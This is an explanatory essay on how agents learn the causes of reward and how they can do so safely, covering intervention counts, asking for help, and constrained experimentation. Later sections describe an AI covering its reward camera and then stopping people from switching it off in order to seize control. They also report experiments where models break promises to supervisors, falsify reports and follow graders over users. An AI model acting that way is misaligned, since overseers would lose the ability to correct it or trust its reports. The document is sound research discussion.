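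Covering them takes fewer tests than it sounds. Say a robot has 30 features and at most three matter. There are 4,060 groups of three, each with eight patterns, or 32,480 patterns in all. A random setting of all 30 features shows a given pattern with probability 1/8, so after m random tests the chance that any pattern is missing is at most

32,480 × (7/8)ᵐ,

which is below 1% when m is 113.

The experimenter can then find the causes by repeated halving. She takes one rewarded and one unrewarded situation and changes half of the features on which they differ in the first to match the second. If the reward changes, she continues with that half, and otherwise with the other half. Within five tests, she has two situations that differ in a single feature and in their reward, so that feature is a cause by definition. She repeats this with pairs that agree on the causes already found, until no such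 pair has different rewards. For three causes, this takes at most 15 more tests, or 128 in all, although 30 features have over a billion combinations.

A person could answer 128 questions in an afternoon, but each would describe an arbitrary mixture of 30 features, and they may have no settled view on a case such as a robot with its headlights on delivering half a parcel at midday in the snow. Questions that change only one or two features of a familiar situation are easier to answer, but they may miss a rule that depends on three features together.

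Choosing the queries also reduces computation. Results for random combinations may contain enough information to identify the k features that matter out of n, but the experimenter still has to find them. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) reports that the fastest known methods take time on the order of n raised to a multiple of k, because nobody knows how to do much better than searching through the possible groups of k features. For 5 features out of 100, there are about 75 million groups. If the experimenter can choose the queries, the time grows only as a polynomial in n and 2ᵏ.

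### Repetitions

All of these counts assume that one test gives a reliable answer. Suppose the reward is a yes or no that arrives about half the time, which gives it a standard deviation σ of 0.5, and a feature raises its frequency by 0.1. To detect a difference of Δ, an experimenter who compares the feature's two settings needs about

2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / Δ²

trials of each. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The result is 392 trials per setting, or 784 altogether. An effect half as large would need four times as many.

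Twenty separate experiments would need 15,680 trials. If the experimenter randomises all twenty features in every trial, each trial counts towards all twenty comparisons, and 784 trials could be enough. Medical researchers call this a factorial design. *Using the multiphase optimization strategy*, the protocol of an HIV care study, describes a factorial experiment that tests five parts of a care programme with 512 participants, where five separate experiments would need 2,560.

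If each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, an experimenter who tests twenty irrelevant features will, on average, mistake one for a cause. Testing each feature at 0.25% instead keeps the chance of any such mistake at 5%, but raises the number of trials needed to about 747 per setting, or roughly 1,500 in total. That is still less than a tenth of what the separate experiments would need.

The saving depends on how the features combine. *Combining factorial and multi-arm multi-stage platform designs to evaluate multiple interventions efficiently* explains that a factorial trial can test two treatments with the sample of an ordinary two-arm trial if neither treatment changes the effect of the other. Detecting such a change often takes about four times as many participants, according to *Urgently seeking efficiency and sustainability of clinical trials in global health*. With two features and N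 trials, the estimate of one feature's effect compares two halves of the data and has variance 4σ²/N. The estimate of the interaction compares four quarters and has variance 16σ²/N, which is four times as large. The interaction between the stairwell switches would still be easy to detect with both randomised, because it is so large.

Formal guarantees can require far more repetitions than this. Konobeev and colleagues calculate how many times their search must repeat each intervention to find the right causes with a chosen probability. With eight yes-or-no features, effects of at least 0.1 and a 5% chance of error, their formula gives about 53,000 repetitions per setting. The calculation allows noisier rewards than the one above and protects against an error in any comparison the search might make. This figure is a cautious upper limit, and a practical experiment could probably stop much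 earlier. Even a search that tests only 2.72 features on average may take many trials, and on a live system some of those trials reduce the reward.

### Choosing interventions from noisy data

An experimenter who gathers data in rounds can use earlier results to choose the next intervention. *Active Invariant Causal Prediction* (Gamella and Heinze-Deml, 2020) does this without learning the whole causal graph. The method relies on the fact that the relationship between an outcome and its direct causes stays the same when someone intervenes elsewhere in the system.

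The method tests each set of features to see whether the outcome depends on them in the same way under all the interventions so far. It classifies as causes only the features that appear in every set that passes.

Suppose the parcel is the cause of reward, and half the robot's rounds have a parcel and a lit porch while the other half have neither. The designer first switches the light on or off by coin flip. A lit porch used to guarantee a reward and now coincides with one only half the time, so the light alone fails the test. The parcel passes, but so does the empty set, because the reward still arrives on half of all rounds. No variable belongs to every passing set, so the method identifies no cause. If the designer instead leaves parcels at random on 90% of rounds, the overall frequency of reward rises from 50% to 90%. The empty set and the light alone both fail, and every set that passes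 includes the parcel.

Intervening on a true cause is therefore especially informative, but the experimenter doesn't know in advance which features are causes. Gamella and Heinze-Deml compare three ways of narrowing the choice. The first is to intervene only on features that help predict the outcome in the original data. The second is to permanently drop a feature if intervening on it left the outcome's distribution unchanged. The third is to temporarily skip features that appear in fewer than half of the feature sets that pass the invariance test.

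The tests of these strategies used 300 simulated linear systems of 12 variables, with 10, 100 or 1,000 observations per intervention. Choosing interventions by prediction worked well at first but often got stuck, because a cause missing from the initial list was never tested. Dropping features with no effect was the most reliable strategy across sample sizes when interventions were strong, but with weaker interventions it could drop a true cause by mistake. Random choice was slow, but over 50 interventions it was among the most robust strategies, because errors in earlier rounds didn't affect its choices.

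In these tests, Gamella and Heinze-Deml's method kept the probability of selecting any false cause below the chosen limit of 1%. It often selected nothing at first and gradually approached the full set of causes. A Bayesian method called ABCD found more of the causes in the first few rounds but still selected some false ones after 50 rounds. The better choice depends on whether missing a cause or selecting a false one would do more harm.

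The method works without information about which features an intervention changed, so many off-target changes are acceptable. But an intervention may affect the outcome only through the listed features. The switch that also cut the power to the doorbell camera would break this rule unless the camera's power was on the list. Computation is another limit, because each added feature doubles the number of possible sets of features.

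### Earning reward with an unknown graph

Several recent results count the reward lost during the search instead of the number of interventions. Shahverdikondori and colleagues proved a lower bound on this loss for an agent that can set m of n features at a time and knows only that k of them directly affect the reward. For yes-or-no features, the loss over T rounds grows at least in proportion to the square root of

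T × max( C(n, k) / C(m, k), 2ᵏ ),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from n. With 20 features and three causes, the second factor is 1,140 if the agent can set three features at a time, 9.5 if it can set ten, and 8 if it can set all of them. Setting more features at once helps because each trial then tests many groups of three.

Knowing how the features affect one another doesn't improve this bound. The bound is compatible with the success of Konobeev and colleagues' search because the two results make different assumptions. Konobeev and colleagues assume that every feature upstream of the reward shifts its average, so their search can use those shifts to find the causes. Shahverdikondori and colleagues allow rewards that arrive only for one exact combination, so trying a nearly correct combination gives no sign that it is close.

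*Linear Causal Bandits* (Yan and Tajer, 2024) considers soft interventions, which change a variable without cutting it off from its usual causes. Knowing the reward's direct causes is then not enough to choose the best action, because variables further upstream still affect the reward. The paper's algorithm therefore intervenes repeatedly on each variable and estimates the causes of all of them. In its bound on lost reward, the number of variables adds a term that doesn't grow with the number of rounds. The length of the longest causal path matters much more, because the term that does grow with the number of rounds increases exponentially with that length. Both results assume that effects are linear.

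Hidden confounders also make it unsafe to look only for the reward's direct causes. *Partial Structure Discovery is Sufficient for No-regret Learning in Causal Bandits* (2024) shows that an agent still needs to learn only part of the graph for its average loss per round to shrink towards zero. If it learned none of the graph, it would have to consider interventions on every subset of the variables, which is over a million subsets for 20 variables.

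### Where the counts stop applying

Every bound assumes that all the causes of reward are on the list. Suppose the reward requires a parcel and a charged doorbell battery, but nobody listed the battery. If the battery stays charged throughout, an experimenter who tests the parcel and the light perfectly will still conclude that only the parcel matters, and repeating the tests will seem to confirm it. If the battery sometimes fails, the same setting will sometimes earn a reward and sometimes not. The experimenter may mistake this for noise and run more trials instead of adding the missing feature to the list.

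Some features on the list are outside the designer's control. The designer can randomise the parcel and the light, but not whether it is evening or whether the customer is home. If the customer is home every evening and never during the day, experiments on the parcel and the light cannot show whether the evening or her presence affects the reward, however many the designer runs. The designer has to wait for an evening when the customer is out, or ask her to go out.

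## Whether the interventions are safe to perform

Suppose one of the delivery robot's customers has a garden gate that opens onto a busy road. A small child plays in the garden, so her parents keep the gate shut, and it is shut in every record. The robot therefore cannot tell from the records whether the reward depends on the gate, and it could learn as much from opening the gate as from switching off the porch light.

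Some features stay constant in the records by accident, like a light on a timer, and others because people know it is dangerous to change them. An agent that seeks out whatever its records lack will eventually try some of the changes people have taken the most care to prevent.

### Why an agent on its own cannot be sure of both

The difficulty can be set out as an argument:

1. To learn from its own experience whether the reward depends on a feature, an agent has to see that feature vary.
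2. Varying some features does harm that nobody can undo.
3. The agent does not know in advance which features those are.
4. So without outside knowledge, it cannot be sure of both finding the causes of reward and avoiding irreversible harm.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) reduce the problem to a choice they call "Heaven or Hell" in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. One of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to tell which is which. Suppose the rewards are 1 and 0 per step. An agent that picks the first action with probability p ends up in Hell with probability 1 − p if that action leads to Heaven, and with probability p if it leads to Hell. One of these probabilities is at least 1/2, so whatever p is, the agent loses at least (T − 1)/2 on average over T steps in one of the two possible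 worlds.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that an agent whose behaviour is guaranteed to become optimal in the long run will eventually either be destroyed or lose the ability to reach any state that would destroy it. This happens because the agent has to try everything infinitely often. The theorem assumes that near-perfect reward is not available forever, since such reward could give the agent a reason to stop exploring.

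Noisy rewards make interventions more dangerous because each test needs repeating. Detecting a modest effect took 784 trials in the earlier calculation. If each trial has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing irreparable harm, the chance of completing all 784 without such harm is 0.999^784, or about 46%.

Most learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that every error is recoverable, for example because someone regularly resets the agent to its starting point. Plaut and colleagues identify a less obvious version of this assumption, which is to judge an agent only by how well it does from the state it has reached. An agent in Hell then counts as a success, because no action there is better than any other.

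A designer can sometimes make a dangerous test reversible by preparing for it. For example, the child's parents could take her indoors while the robot opens the gate. The test would then safely show whether opening the gate affects the reward when nobody is in the garden, but it would not show the danger to the child, because she would not be there.

### Asking about behaviour that never happened

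An agent can also learn about a feature without changing it in reality, by asking a person to judge an imagined case. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a runaway train. One possible reward rule minimises the number of people harmed, and another forbids diverting the train towards anyone. They disagree only when both tracks have people on them and the current track has more. Nobody would stage that situation, but the agent can ask a person what should happen in it.

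Their method, ReQueST, works as follows:

1. Train a model of how the environment responds to actions, using recorded behaviour.
2. Use it to generate sequences of behaviour that should be informative.
3. Ask a person to label each moment as good, unsafe or neutral, and train several reward models on the labels.
4. Repeat until the person is satisfied, then let the agent plan with the learned models.

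Each generated sequence τ maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J measures how useful the sequence would be, p is its probability under the model of the environment, and λ sets how realistic it has to be. The method uses four versions of J. One favours sequences on which the reward models disagree. Another favours high predicted reward, which exposes mistakes that an agent would exploit. The remaining two favour low predicted reward, to collect examples of unsafe behaviour, and novelty.

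In a navigation test, the agent started near its goal during training but near a trap in deployment. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe position without the agent visiting any of them, and the deployed agent never entered the trap. Methods that could ask only about places the agent had visited did not learn about any of the unsafe positions, and their agents failed 75% of the time. A program with access to the true reward supplied the labels, so the test did not measure how well people answer such questions.

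The weak point is the first step, in which Reddy and colleagues trained the model of the environment on random actions. They acknowledge that this exploration may visit unsafe states. They argue that the risk arises only once, because the same model can serve many later tasks, and they suggest replacing random actions with safe demonstrations or records of past failures. The robot in the garden, exploring at random, might open the gate before anyone had answered a question.

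In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022), people did the exploring instead of the agent. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours moving around a simulated arena with edges they could fall off, and others spent 10 hours judging generated clips. The agent trained from this data, using a method called ReQueST, collected two of three apples on average. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent collected all three, but fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned to avoid it. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them mistakes by the contractors.

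The model of the environment did not need to contain any falls. When Rahtz and colleagues discarded every recording with an unsafe state and collected new judgments, the agent was about as safe as before. The contractors had given low rewards to positions close to the edge, and safe recordings can include many of these. Some dangers have no such intermediate states. For example, a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe the moment it opens its gripper. For such cases, Rahtz and colleagues suggest training on plastic cups, in the hope that the model generalises.

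The garden gate is more like the cup than the cliff. A person knows what she thinks of a child in the road, so the robot can ask her about that outcome without a model of the environment. But the robot also has to know that opening the gate could lead to a child in the road. A model trained only on shut gates might generate a clip in which the gate swings open and the child keeps playing, and the person would reasonably label it harmless.

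Hand-written simulators have the same limitation. Opening a simulated gate harms nobody, but it can reveal only the causal rules that someone wrote into the simulator. If the simulated child never leaves the garden, every test will suggest that the gate is safe to open, even though a real child might wander out.

### Recognising what cannot be undone

An agent that could recognise irreversible states could avoid them when experimenting. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) train a classifier to recognise such states. They call a state irreversible if the agent cannot return from it to its starting conditions without help, for instance after a robot arm has pushed an object off the table. The agent receives a penalty for entering these states and asks a person for a reset when the classifier estimates a less than 50% chance that the current state is reversible.

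The person who resets the robot also labels the states it has passed through as reversible or irreversible. Every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so the label changes at most once per run. A binary search can find that change by asking the person about only 10 or so states in a run of 1,000 steps. In a maze, Xie and colleagues needed 3,260 labels to cover 200,000 states. In two tasks with simulated objects, the agent needed 80 and 124 resets, roughly one for every 25,000 steps.

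The classifier learns from irreversible states that the agent has already entered, and Xie and colleagues say that some of these visits are inevitable during exploration. This is acceptable when a person can undo the result, for example by putting a mug back on the table, but not when the first such state is a collision with a child in the road.

In the maze, the classifier also labelled almost everything off the route to the goal as irreversible, including places the agent could have left. This error helped the agent by leaving it less of the maze to explore. But for an agent trying to find the causes of reward, it would rule out many safe experiments along with the dangerous ones.

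### Asking a mentor before acting

An agent can ask for help when a situation looks unfamiliar, instead of learning from its own accidents. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this on CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). Agents trained with the coin at the far right run past it when it is elsewhere. The researchers let such an agent ask for help whenever it was uncertain about its next action. A second agent, trained with coins in random places, then chose the action.

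Help raised the success rate even when the agent rarely asked for it. But the agent made most of its requests at the right-hand wall, after it had already missed the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better, probably because more of the help arrived early. In another method, the agent asked for help when a program flagged the agent's observations as unusual, which at best worked as well as asking at random.

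To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs on the test levels to decide when the agent should ask. With the first, which received the screen as input, the agent asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. With the second, which received only the agent's internal representation of the screen, the agent asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it was not (13.4%). The second program had learned to make the agent ask near ledges instead. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's representation probably does not include the coin.

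The gate could disappear from the robot's representation in the same way. A feature that never varies in training doesn't help predict reward, so training does little to make the network represent it. The robot would then be least likely to ask about the features it has no evidence about.

#### What a mentor can guarantee

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) works out when asking a mentor is enough to avoid catastrophe. In each of T rounds, an agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what she would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding it is the product of these probabilities. Regret is the mentor's overall chance minus the agent's.

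The agent needs some way to apply the mentor's answer to similar situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that using the mentor's action for situation x′ in situation x lowers the chance of safety by at most L times the distance between x and x′. They call this assumption local generalisation.

This assumption alone is not enough. In the worst case, any agent that asks the mentor in a shrinking share of rounds becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe as T grows, even if the mentor never would. The construction divides the situations into many small sections, in each of which one of two actions is right, with no pattern between sections. Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, with L = 1. At least 90% of sections never receive a question, so the agent guesses in about 900,000 rounds and is wrong in about 450,000. Each wrong action carries an average catastrophe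 risk of 1 in 40,000, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

The result changes if the mentor's policy belongs to a known family that is simple enough to learn. The agent mostly follows a standard learning algorithm, which keeps its mistakes rare. It asks whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the proposed action, so each remaining mistake is cheap. For two actions, the expected regret is then at most of the order of

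(dL/σ) · T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T,

where n is the number of features that describe a situation, d measures the complexity of the family of policies, and no situation is more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be under a uniform draw. The number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Both the regret and the share of rounds with questions therefore approach zero, but the number of features makes a great difference. With a million rounds, and leaving out all the other factors in the bounds, the powers of T come to:

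| Features | Share of rounds with a question | Regret factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 3 | 37% | 0.14 |
| 10 | 72% | 0.52 |

These figures show how the bounds scale but do not predict how a particular agent would perform. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the result to agents that must also earn reward in a world where errors are permanent. The extended result has the same weakness when there are many features, and Plaut and colleagues note that it requires a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is. CoinRun shows how hard that requirement is to meet. If the robot's features leave out the gate, the measured distance between a garden with the gate open and one with it shut is zero, so the robot has no reason to ask.

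Both theorems guarantee that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor, not that it will find out what causes reward. The algorithms never use the rewards they receive. If the mentor always keeps the gate shut, the agent learns to do the same and doesn't find out whether the reward depends on the gate. To learn that, it would have to ask the mentor about the reward itself, as in the expert queries described earlier.

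### Testing within limits

Recent work lets agents experiment, but only within limits that someone sets beforehand. *Causal Bayesian Optimization* (2026) surveys methods that use a causal graph to choose interventions. One of them accepts an intervention only if

E[C | do(X = x)] ≥ λ,

where C measures something that must stay safe and λ is the lowest acceptable average. An average can hide rare disasters. If C is 1 when the child is safe and 0 otherwise, a threshold of 0.99 allows a 1% risk in every test. The designer also has to think of C in the first place, and the method becomes harder to run as constraints multiply.

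It may be uncertain which settings are safe. In *Causal Online Learning of Safe Regions in Cloud Radio Access Networks* (2026), a program estimates which settings of a mobile network are safe and experiments only among those. It picks the setting with the most uncertainty per unit of cost, so it would choose a test with uncertainty 3 and cost 1 over one with uncertainty 4 and cost 2. Such estimates usually assume that similar settings have similar effects, which suits a setting that can change in small steps better than a gate that is either open or shut.

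Rovai (2026), in *CIVeX*, applies a similar idea to language-model agents that can delete data or restart services. A program checks each proposed action against one or more causal graphs and returns one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | When CIVeX returns it |
|---|---|
| Execute | Past data can determine the effect under every graph, even the most pessimistic estimate is good enough, and the cost is acceptable |
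| Reject | Past data can determine the effect, but the estimate is too low or the cost too high |
| Experiment | Past data cannot determine the effect, and the action is cheap and reversible |
| Abstain | Past data cannot determine the effect, and the action is costly or irreversible |

In one example, an agent proposes adding an index to a database. The estimated saving is 3.10 milliseconds, with a lower confidence bound of 2.85, so CIVeX allows the change. If a hidden common cause might explain the saving, CIVeX calls for an experiment instead.

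On simulated tasks in which hidden causes made harmful actions look good, CIVeX never approved a harmful action. It scored 2.23 points per task, compared with 2.76 for a program that knew the true effects and 0.99 for one that always abstained. Abstaining earned points because about half of the actions were harmful. Among the methods that didn't know the true effects, only CIVeX outscored constant abstention without approving any harmful actions.

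If the graph is correct, the chance that CIVeX approves a harmful action is at most 5% per proposal at the usual setting. Over 200 proposals, that allows up to 10 harmful actions on average. Rovai tested CIVeX with one graph at a time, so the rule that every graph must agree is untested. The benchmark's experiments also always returned clean randomised data.

CIVeX also receives a label for each action indicating whether it is reversible. It therefore assumes the knowledge that the agent lacked in the original argument. This is reasonable for a database with backups, where an engineer can list the commands that nobody can undo, but irreversible actions are much harder to list in a garden.

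### Acting only where the hypotheses agree

An agent can also skip testing and act only where the same action is best under every reward rule that fits its records. The robot of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues behaves similarly. It avoided unfamiliar lava by planning for the worst plausible reward.

We can use the porch example to calculate how much reward this caution gives up. Four rules fit the records: "M", "L", "M and L" and "M or L". Suppose a rewarded delivery is worth 1, taking a parcel back to the depot is worth 0, and leaving a parcel where no reward arrives is worth −c because the parcel is lost. On a lit porch, leaving the parcel earns the reward under all four rules. On a dark porch, it earns the reward only under "M" and "M or L". The cautious robot therefore delivers to lit porches and takes every other parcel back.

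Over 100 lit porches and 100 dark ones, it earns 100. If dark deliveries count, it could have earned 200. If they don't, it has lost nothing by holding back. One delivery to a dark porch would settle the question, and with equal weight on the four rules the expected gain from trying it on the first dark porch is

½ · 100 − ½ · c.

Testing produces a net gain on average if c is below 100. The average gain is 45 when c = 10, and the average loss is 200 when c = 500. The cautious robot never tests, so it has learned nothing after 200 porches.

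One answer from the designer would be enough to change the robot's behaviour. If she says that parcels on dark porches count, only "M" and "M or L" remain, and under both the robot should deliver everywhere. It still won't know whether a lit porch with an empty mat earns a reward, but it doesn't need to know that to do its job.

Without such answers, if any rule is possible, the rules that fit the records agree about the reward only in situations already recorded. Each added feature makes those situations a smaller share of all possible situations.

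Abstaining also has to be safe. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies agents that can always choose a safe fallback action, in problems where the possible losses have no limit. Returning a parcel to the depot is usually safe, but may not be if the parcel contains urgent medicine. If a car's hypotheses conflict, stopping in the fast lane is not a safe way to abstain.

Agreement among the hypotheses is reassuring only if one of them is right. None of the four porch rules mentions the gate, so all four imply that opening it makes no difference. If the gate stood between the robot and the mat, the robot would therefore open it. The designer could tell the robot to treat every feature that has never varied as a possible cause of harm. The robot would then leave the gate shut even if nobody had thought about the child, provided it could detect the gate. But it would also refuse to deliver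 to a house with a new doormat.

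## When experiments lead an agent to the reward signal itself

An experiment can harm nobody, correctly identify the cause of the reward signal, and still leave the designer worse off than if the agent had never run it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that sufficiently capable agents will tend to run such experiments.

Michael Cohen describes the thought experiment behind the argument in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box shows how well the world is going as a number between 0 and 1, so measuring what people want is not a problem. A camera films the box, a program reads the number in the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward. Nobody can give the agent a complete model of the real world, so it has to learn from experience what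 raises the reward.

Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. The display hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box, and the camera hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera records. The two numbers have always agreed, so more data of the same kind would not show which hypothesis is right.

The agent could use a sheet of paper to distinguish the display hypothesis from the camera hypothesis. Suppose the box displays 0.6, and the agent holds a sheet with a 1 on it in front of the lens. The display hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6, and the camera hypothesis predicts 1. The reward is 1, so the agent rejects the display hypothesis.

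### What the argument assumes

The argument concerns an agent that plans over the long term and learns its goal from what it observes. Cohen defends six further assumptions in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* (2022):

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does. It therefore considers both explanations of its reward.
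2. It understands the costs and benefits of gathering information, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It does not start with an overwhelming bias towards the display hypothesis.
4. A test that separates the hypotheses is possible, and costs little under either of them.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it. This includes gaining lasting control of what the camera sees.
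6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat less capable opponents in any game that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions lead to the agent putting a sheet of paper in front of the camera. The last two, which are about power, lead to Cohen's much larger conclusion. People would switch off an agent caught covering the lens, so an agent that wanted the highest reward for as long as possible would first make sure that nobody could stop it. It would then put every available resource into protecting the camera, even against comets, and leave none for growing food. Using other agents to guard it would not help if they also aimed at reward, because it could offer to secure their reward too. Cohen added up generous probabilities for every way of avoiding this outcome and still got a 39% chance of catastrophe. Those probabilities are his personal estimates, and the causal part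 of the argument doesn't depend on them.

### A correct answer that the designer did not want

The experiment succeeds as causal inference. The number on the box affects the reward only through the camera's picture. Changing the picture while the box stays the same changes the reward, but changing the box while paper covers the lens does not.

The designer, however, wanted the reward to represent the number on the box. On the dark porch, too, a cause of the signal differed from something the designer cares about, but there the faulty signal only deprived the robot of a reward it deserved. Here the fault produces reward, and the agent has learned how to get it.

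Further experiments would not make the agent give up the conclusion that sending the reward is itself what pleased the designer. As Cohen and colleagues write, "no observation can refute that". Anything the agent learns about its reward reaches it through the channel that the camera hypothesis describes, so that hypothesis always predicts the reward correctly.

The designer could also intervene during training by holding false numbers in front of the camera and pressing a button to mark the resulting rewards as invalid. In the interview with Hear This Idea, Cohen points out that a slightly longer version of the camera hypothesis would still fit, namely that the reward is what the camera sees unless someone has pressed the button. He thinks it is worth studying whether enough of these corrections could make the camera hypothesis so complicated that the agent never considers it.

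### Whether the test is worth its cost

The assumptions about cost and prior belief are easier to judge with numbers. Let p be the probability that the agent gives the camera hypothesis, g the extra reward per step that it could earn by controlling the picture, T the number of future steps it cares about, and c the cost of the test. If nobody interferes, the test is worth running when

p · g · T > c.

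If the box usually displays 0.6, g is 0.4. With p at 1 in 1,000 and a test that forfeits one full step of reward, the agent should run the test if it plans more than 2,500 steps ahead. A myopic agent, which plans only for the next few rewards, should not run it. Cohen accepts that myopia would undermine the fourth assumption, but he expects many developers to want agents that plan further ahead.

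The value of p depends on how complicated the camera hypothesis is compared with its rival. If each extra bit of description halves a hypothesis's starting probability, ten extra bits give odds of about 1 in 1,000, and thirty give about 1 in a billion. With thirty extra bits, the agent would have to care about more than 2.5 billion steps. Cohen gives the example of a program that has only seen chess positions. For that program, "reward comes from winning" is a far simpler theory than one involving a planet, a computer and a memory cell that records the result, so the program would probably never test the difference. An agent that works in offices or warehouses already needs a detailed model of computers and cameras, so the camera hypothesis adds little to that model.

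A harder objection is that people might notice the test and switch the agent off. Suppose this happens with probability s and costs the agent 0.6 per step from then on. Ignoring other costs, the test is worth running only if

p · 0.4 · (1 − s) · T > s · 0.6 · T.

T cancels out, so planning further ahead does not make the test more attractive. When p is 1 in 1,000, the agent should run the test only if the risk is below about 1 in 1,500. Even when p is one half, it should not run the test if the risk is above 25%.

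Cohen replies that the agent needs only one test that requires little sacrifice, and a very capable agent can search a huge range of tests for one that nobody would notice. It is hard to show that no such test exists. The agent may not have to act at all. A cleaner who walks in front of the camera runs the same experiment by accident, just as a blown bulb would test the porch light.

Some designs avoid the test. An agent that stops learning after training, for example, cannot use the result. Cohen has designed a pessimistic agent, which breaks the second assumption by planning for bad cases. If it planned for the worse of the two hypotheses, it would raise the number on the box and leave the camera alone, because that earns a high reward under both hypotheses. Like the cautious delivery robot, it would give up some reward.

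### Whether trained agents aim at reward at all

The discussion so far concerns an agent that tries to maximise reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that reinforcement learning will not generally produce such an agent. In the common training methods he had in mind, the reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to adjust the network. These adjustments strengthen whatever computations led to the rewarded behaviour, and those computations need not be about reward.

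Suppose a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot earns these rewards, its network is processing information about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens those computations. If the robot later discovers what the button does, the robot has no reason to press it. Doing so would work against its goal, since the rewards would train it to press the button instead of putting rubbish in the bin.

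Training selects equally for high reward and for everything that goes along with it, such as reaching the bin, so this selection doesn't show that the agent will pursue reward itself. Evolution selected for reproductive success, yet people mostly pursue other things. On this view, the reward signal is one more feature that agrees with the task throughout training, and an agent can fit the training data without pursuing it.

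Whether reward is an agent's optimization target depends partly on its algorithm. *When Is Reward Ever the Optimization Target?*, a forum question prompted by Turner's essay, mentions a reply from the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. That range plainly includes programs that predict the reward from each plan and choose the plan with the highest prediction, as Cohen's agent does.

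Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, 50 times each. It can't know beforehand what counts as success, so it has to watch the score, guess what raises it, test the guess and act on the result. Cohen argues that an agent that does this well is deliberately pursuing reward, whatever the training algorithm did to its network. Having learned that this works in new games, it would probably try it elsewhere. Cohen also rejects the comparison with people. They have innate drives that they didn't learn through reward, so they are a poor guide to systems whose goals come only from training.

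Critics answered that a player who wants a high score doesn't necessarily want to get it by cheating. Cohen responded that the deeper motive makes no difference if the agent keeps revising its idea of success to match the rewards it observes.

The argument of Cohen and colleagues depends on that condition. The video games show that a capable agent must be able to work out where reward comes from, but not that it will change its goal when it finds out. A robot whose training had fixed its goal as delivering parcels could run the sheet-of-paper test, learn that the camera decides its reward, and go on delivering parcels. The argument applies to an agent whose goal stays open, meaning that each new reward is evidence about what it should be doing.

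Turner now considers agents that aim at reward more likely than he did in 2022, because language models learn what reward is from text before reinforcement learning begins, and training can then strengthen their existing reasoning about it. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce such agents spontaneously. He distinguishes aiming at reward from finding unintended ways to satisfy a task's checks, such as writing the expected answers directly into a program. As evidence, he cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead a model step by step towards editing its own reward function, and the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

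A commenter on his *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* takes a position in between. They think models such as OpenAI's o3 want to "solve the task", where the task is closer to whatever earns reward than to what people intended. In their view, such a model might tamper with a test, but it would not rewire its reward.

### What models do when they believe the grader disagrees

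It is hard to tell from ordinary behaviour whether a model follows its grader, the automated process that scores its work, or the people it works for, because the two usually want the same thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by intervening on what the model believes. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers one coding style and users who prefer another. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The measure is

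The difference is the rate of style f when the grader prefers it and users do not, minus its rate when users prefer it and the grader does not.

A positive result means that the model follows the grader's preferences over users'. The documents have to describe both sets of preferences, because a model that learned only the grader's might treat them as the users' too. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models, each trained to please a different party: a grader, users or the developer's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, though the model trained to please users still leaned towards the grader on three of four tests.

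They then applied it to four stages of a training run for o3 that left out safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the models sided with the grader more as training went on, while their choices in conflicts between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and uncertain on the other two.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

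| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents attributed the opposite preference to the developer's leadership. These results are evidence against the idea that the late model was trying only to solve the task, because such a model would have broken its promise whichever belief it held. The pattern was similar in a test where the model could falsify reports.

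Models that had learned to cheat on tests also responded more to the grader. For one coding style, the average shift in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

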